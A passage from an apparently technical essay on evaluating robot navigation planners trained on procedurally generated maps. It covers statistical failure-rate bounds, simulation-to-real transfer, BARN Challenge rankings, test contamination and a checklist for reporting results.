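| The simulator reproduces the robot's sensors and movement | Build one layout both physically and in the simulator, and compare many runs |

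Under the first assumption, the tester can bound the planner's failure rate on real maps. If no map is more than ten times as likely among real maps as it is from the generator, a failure rate below 0.3% on generated maps means a rate below 3% on real ones, but the factor of ten is hard to justify.

Even when the third assumption holds, it gives only a weak guarantee. A planner that passes on all ten kinds of map tested could still fail on up to 26% of all kinds, at 95% confidence. In practice, researchers choose kinds of map because they are available, so the sample is not random.

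Sampling the real maps avoids these assumptions. If a planner solves one task in each of 30 randomly chosen buildings, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate for that population of buildings and tasks is below 9.5%. This limit is much looser than 0.3%, but it applies to the buildings the tester cares about.

### Controlled settings and random variety

Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, review tests of agents that must act in new environments without further training. They point out that procedural generation makes it hard to measure generalisation along one factor, such as corridor width. A tester has to label the generated maps or take the generator apart to expose the settings that control that factor, and either takes significant effort.

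Grid maps are fairly easy to label, because a short program can count loops and dead ends. But labels don't separate the effects of properties that change together, as loops and dead ends often do. Their effects on the planner are easier to tell apart when the tester uses a generator setting that changes one and holds the other fixed.

Testing only with randomly generated obstacles can hide real differences between planners. In *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Autonomous Navigation*, Xu, Liu and colleagues trained simulated robots to cross areas with moving obstacles. When 10 to 15 boxes moved in random directions, planners with a memory of earlier sensor readings did no better than a planner without one. The researchers also designed a harder scene, in which two long walls moved in opposite directions and the robot could pass only while they moved apart. In that scene,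 the best planner with memory succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 67% for the planner without it.

The same researchers also provide evidence for random variety. They trained robots on different numbers of maps with fixed obstacles, then tested them on 50 new maps from the same set.

| Training maps | 5 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on new maps | 43% | 54% | 65% | 72% | 74% |

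The gap between success on training maps and on new maps shrank from about 56 percentage points with five training maps to about 15 with 100. These figures imply that success on the training maps fell from about 99% to 87%, which accounts for about 12 points of the 41-point reduction. Going from 100 to 250 maps made little difference. All the maps came from one generator, so the experiment shows that training on more maps reduces memorisation, but not that it prepares a robot for a different kind of building.

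Random variety also covers combinations that nobody thought to test, which controlled settings cannot. A generator can provide some variety and some control if it draws its settings at random for each map and saves them with the map's seed. The tester can then report an average over a broad range of maps and still sort the failures by any setting.

### Simulation-trained planners on a physical robot

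Jestel and colleagues ran three of their planners on a small wheeled robot without further training, and they describe four runs. In an open arena with tables, traffic cones, containers and footballs, the planner trained on all four generators reached its goal. The other three runs used a maze-like layout:

| Planner | What happened |
|---|---|
| Trained on sparse maps | Drove straight at the goal and hit a dividing wall |
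| Trained on all four generators | Entered the same dead end twice and never reached the goal |
| Trained on all four, with memory | Tried two dead ends, then reached the goal |

The three planners ranked in the order their simulated maze results predicted, and the first two failed in familiar ways. But Jestel and colleagues do not report how many runs they attempted, so we cannot calculate a success rate. Their introduction describes navigation in the arena as reliable, but one successful run cannot establish that. Even if that run was the only attempt, it would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 95%.

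The robot also located itself on a map of the lab that the researchers had made beforehand, so these runs did not test whether the whole system would work in an unmapped building.

### Planners trained on synthetic maps and tested on scanned ones

In *Planning under Noise with Neural Operators*, Chen, Nam and colleagues (2026) tested a planner on a much wider range of real shapes. Their network, PUN, gives every position a value that should rise towards the goal, and the planner searches up to about ten moves ahead for the highest value. They trained the network on generated maps, then tested it on maps from other sources without retraining it.

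| Test maps | Sources | Maps | Success following the values directly | Success with the short search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional, including terrain on Mars, sea ice, harbours and streets | 11 | 592 | 83.9% | 93.6% |
| Three-dimensional, including lungs, livers, building interiors and the sea floor | 16 | 278 | 66.0% | 89.5% |

The short search accounts for 10 percentage points of the success rate in two dimensions and 24 in three, so the network is only partly responsible for the results. The two-dimensional set also includes one source of synthetic obstacles and one of video game maps. Because the scores combine all sources, a surgeon could not use them to judge how well the planner works in lungs.

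Random disturbances to the robot's movement greatly reduced success. In a separate test that counted any collision as a failure, Chen and colleagues raised the disturbances from the lowest level to the highest. PUN's success rate fell from 91.7% to 45.7% in two dimensions and from 92.0% to 16.0% in three. A*, which plans as if every move will go exactly as intended, fell from 59.0% to 23.7% in two dimensions. A planner that can cope with the shape of a real place can therefore still fail there because the robot does not move exactly as planned.

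Chen and colleagues resampled whole maps to calculate a 95% interval of 89.9% to 93.4% for the 91.7% result. This interval applies to other maps from the same 11 sources, but the result could be very different on maps from another source.

Real maps are not always the hardest. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural-Primitive*, trained a drone planner in simulated fields of random columns and rings, then tested it on three kinds of map, all in simulation:

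| Map | Flights | Success |
|---|---|---|
| New dense maps from the training generator | 250 | 97.2% |
| Scan of a real forest | 150 | 90.7% |
| Cave-like map made with Perlin noise | 150 | 83.3% |

The greater length of the forest and cave flights, 70 to 80 metres instead of 64, explains little of the drop in success. At the same risk per metre, success would fall only from 97.2% to about 96.7%. A likelier explanation is that tree trunks resemble the training columns more than cave walls do. The 7-point difference between the forest and the cave could be due to chance, since its margin of error is almost 8 points. Liu and colleagues also flew a real drone 60 metres through a forest at up to 6.1 metres per second, but they report no success rate for real flights.

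### Whether generated maps rank planners correctly

If planners rank in the same order on generated and real maps, a tester can use the generated maps to choose the best planner, even if the success rates measured on them are not accurate for real maps.

*Neural Navigation Functions for Zero-Shot Generalizable Motion Planning* (Shaffer, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) compares seven learned planners on several sets of maps, with a separate copy of each planner trained for each set. The table gives each planner's average error in predicting the distance to the goal on new maps from the same set.

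| Planner | Square (generated) | Mazes (generated) | House floor plans | City streets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural-NF | 1.5% | 3.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |
| Intrinsic | 4.7% | 4.5% | 7.8% | 6.6% |
| MGN | 3.0% | 39.4% | 19.1% | 9.4% |
| GNO | 3.4% | 38.6% | 19.6% | 10.1% |
| GNN | 3.0% | 39.8% | 19.6% | 10.2% |
| PointNet | 2.8% | 40.5% | 21.3% | 11.4% |
| DeepONet | 4.2% | 40.2% | 21.2% | 14.4% |

Neural-NF and Intrinsic both receive descriptions of the map's shape that do not depend on coordinates. Intrinsic ranks last on the simple Square maps but second on floor plans and streets, so a tester who used only Square would have rejected one of the two best designs. The planners' order on mazes is much closer to their order on floor plans, with a rank correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.06 for Square (1 means identical orders and about 0 means unrelated ones).

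The order of the bottom five on mazes may still be due to chance, because their averages differ by less than two points while individual results vary by about ten. The experiment also compares designs rather than transfer between map types, since nobody trained a planner on mazes and then tested it on floor plans. A lower prediction error does not guarantee better paths either. Chen and colleagues found that one training method gave a slightly lower error than their own (6.08% against 6.15%) but a lower success rate (91.5% against 93.6%).

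The BARN Challenge, a robot competition, tests software on both generated maps and physical courses, so the two sets of results can be compared. Two reports by Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2023, 2024), both titled *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces*, describe two years of the competition. Teams first submit software, either learned or classical, which the organisers run ten times on each of 50 hidden generated maps. The best teams then drive a real robot through three courses made of cardboard boxes. The organisers count the three fastest of five timed runs on each course, so a team can have at most nine successes.

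| Year | Team, in order of simulation score | Simulation score | Physical successes | Physical rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | KUL+FM | 0.2490 | 9 | 1 |
| 2023 | INVENTEC | 0.2445 | 6 | 2 |
| 2023 | University of Almeria | 0.2439 | 5 | 3 |
| 2023 | UT AMRL | 0.2424 | 3 | 5 |
| 2023 | Temple TRAIL | 0.2290 | 0 | 6 |
| 2023 | UVA AMR | 0.2237 | 4 | 4 |
| 2024 | LiCS-KI | 0.4762 | 6 | 1 |
| 2024 | AIMS | 0.4723 | 5 | 3 |
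| 2024 | EIT-NUS | 0.3795 | 0 | 4 |
| 2024 | MLDA_EEE | 0.2476 | 5 | 2 |

The simulation winner also won the physical final in both years. The rank correlation between simulation and physical results was 0.83 in 2023 but only 0.40 in 2024. With four teams, a random order would produce a correlation at least that high 38% of the time.

These figures also reflect how well the teams adapted their software to the physical courses. Teams had 20 minutes to set up on each course, and the 2024 winner added a safety check it had not used in simulation. Temple TRAIL could not attend in 2023, so the organisers ran its simulation software unchanged, and it failed every run. AIMS may have lost places in 2024 because of a software bug related to its sensor data. A good simulation score is therefore better evidence that a team can build a working robot than that its submitted software will work on the robot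 unchanged.

### How a test set stops being out of distribution

A test set is out of distribution only for planners that have not trained on its maps. For example, PUN was not trained on the street maps in Sturtevant's collection, but Shaffer and colleagues trained some of their networks on them.

Planners can also become familiar with a kind of map without training on the test maps. The BARN organisers publish 300 maps and the generator, so teams can train on as many similar maps as they like. The 50 hidden maps can still be used to detect memorisation, but for a planner trained on the public maps they are a held-out test on maps of a familiar kind. As developers add new kinds of map to their training sets, fewer kinds remain unfamiliar. This is good for users, but a higher score on an old test may then reflect broader training data rather than better generalisation.

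Developers can also tune a planner to a test by choosing the version that scores best on it. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions that all have a true success rate of 90%, testing each on a separate set of 1,000 random tasks. The best score will average about 91.8% by chance. Repeated choices like this can fit a planner to the test maps even if none of those maps enter its training data.

Even an unfamiliar test stops distinguishing between planners when their scores reach the maximum. In the 2023 BARN Challenge, the score for a successful run was the ideal travel time divided by the actual time, but any run that took less than four times the ideal time was scored as if it had taken four times as long, so no team could score above 0.25. The top four teams scored within 0.007 of each other in simulation, but then had between three and nine successful physical runs. For 2024 the organisers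 lowered the limit to twice the ideal time, which raised the maximum score to 0.5 and spread the scores out again.

New random seeds produce fresh maps, but they do not help if developers have tuned to the generator. Changing the layout between trials also helps only partly. *Threading the Needle* (2025) describes 2016 drone trials for DARPA, a US military research agency, in which the organisers moved obstacles and starting positions to prevent overfitting to the course. A stronger approach is to keep a new generator private, use it for a single comparison, and then publish it. After that, testers can use it for diagnosis but should no longer assume its maps are unfamiliar.

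### A checklist for reporting a test

The following details let other people judge a result or repeat the test.

| What to report | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Generator code, settings, seeds and filters | A name such as "Prim" does not specify the maps |
| Density, connectivity, loops, dead ends and corridor widths after filtering | Readers can compare the test maps with their own |
| Rules for movement and for choosing starts and goals | These can change both difficulty and path length |
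| Training maps of every planner, including baselines and any planner it imitates | A test can be unfamiliar to one planner and familiar to another |
| Everything the planner receives, such as a full map or an A* path | Another program may be doing the planning |
| Number of versions tried, and the maps used to choose between them | Choosing on the test maps inflates the score |
| Results of a classical planner on the same tasks | Readers can see whether the tasks are harder than usual |
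| Results for each map source, with separate counts for each type of failure | Averages can hide a source on which the planner fails |
| Number of maps, tasks per map and training runs | Many tasks on a few maps give less information than they seem to |
| Every physical run attempted, and all changes made on site | One successful run does not give a success rate |
| The population of maps that each confidence statement covers | Readers can see where a further assumption begins |
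| Date of the test and any earlier use of the maps | Developers may have tuned to them since |

With invented figures, the central claim of such a report might read as follows:

A network trained on 100,000 Wilson mazes solved all 1,000 test tasks, each on a different new maze from the same generator. Its failure rate on such tasks is below 0.3%, with 95% confidence. It then attempted one task in each of 30 schools, drawn at random from a city's list, and failed in two. Its failure rate on tasks of this kind in the city's schools is between 0.8% and 22%, with 95% confidence. The developers had not used any of the schools' floor plans before the test, and they changed nothing during it.
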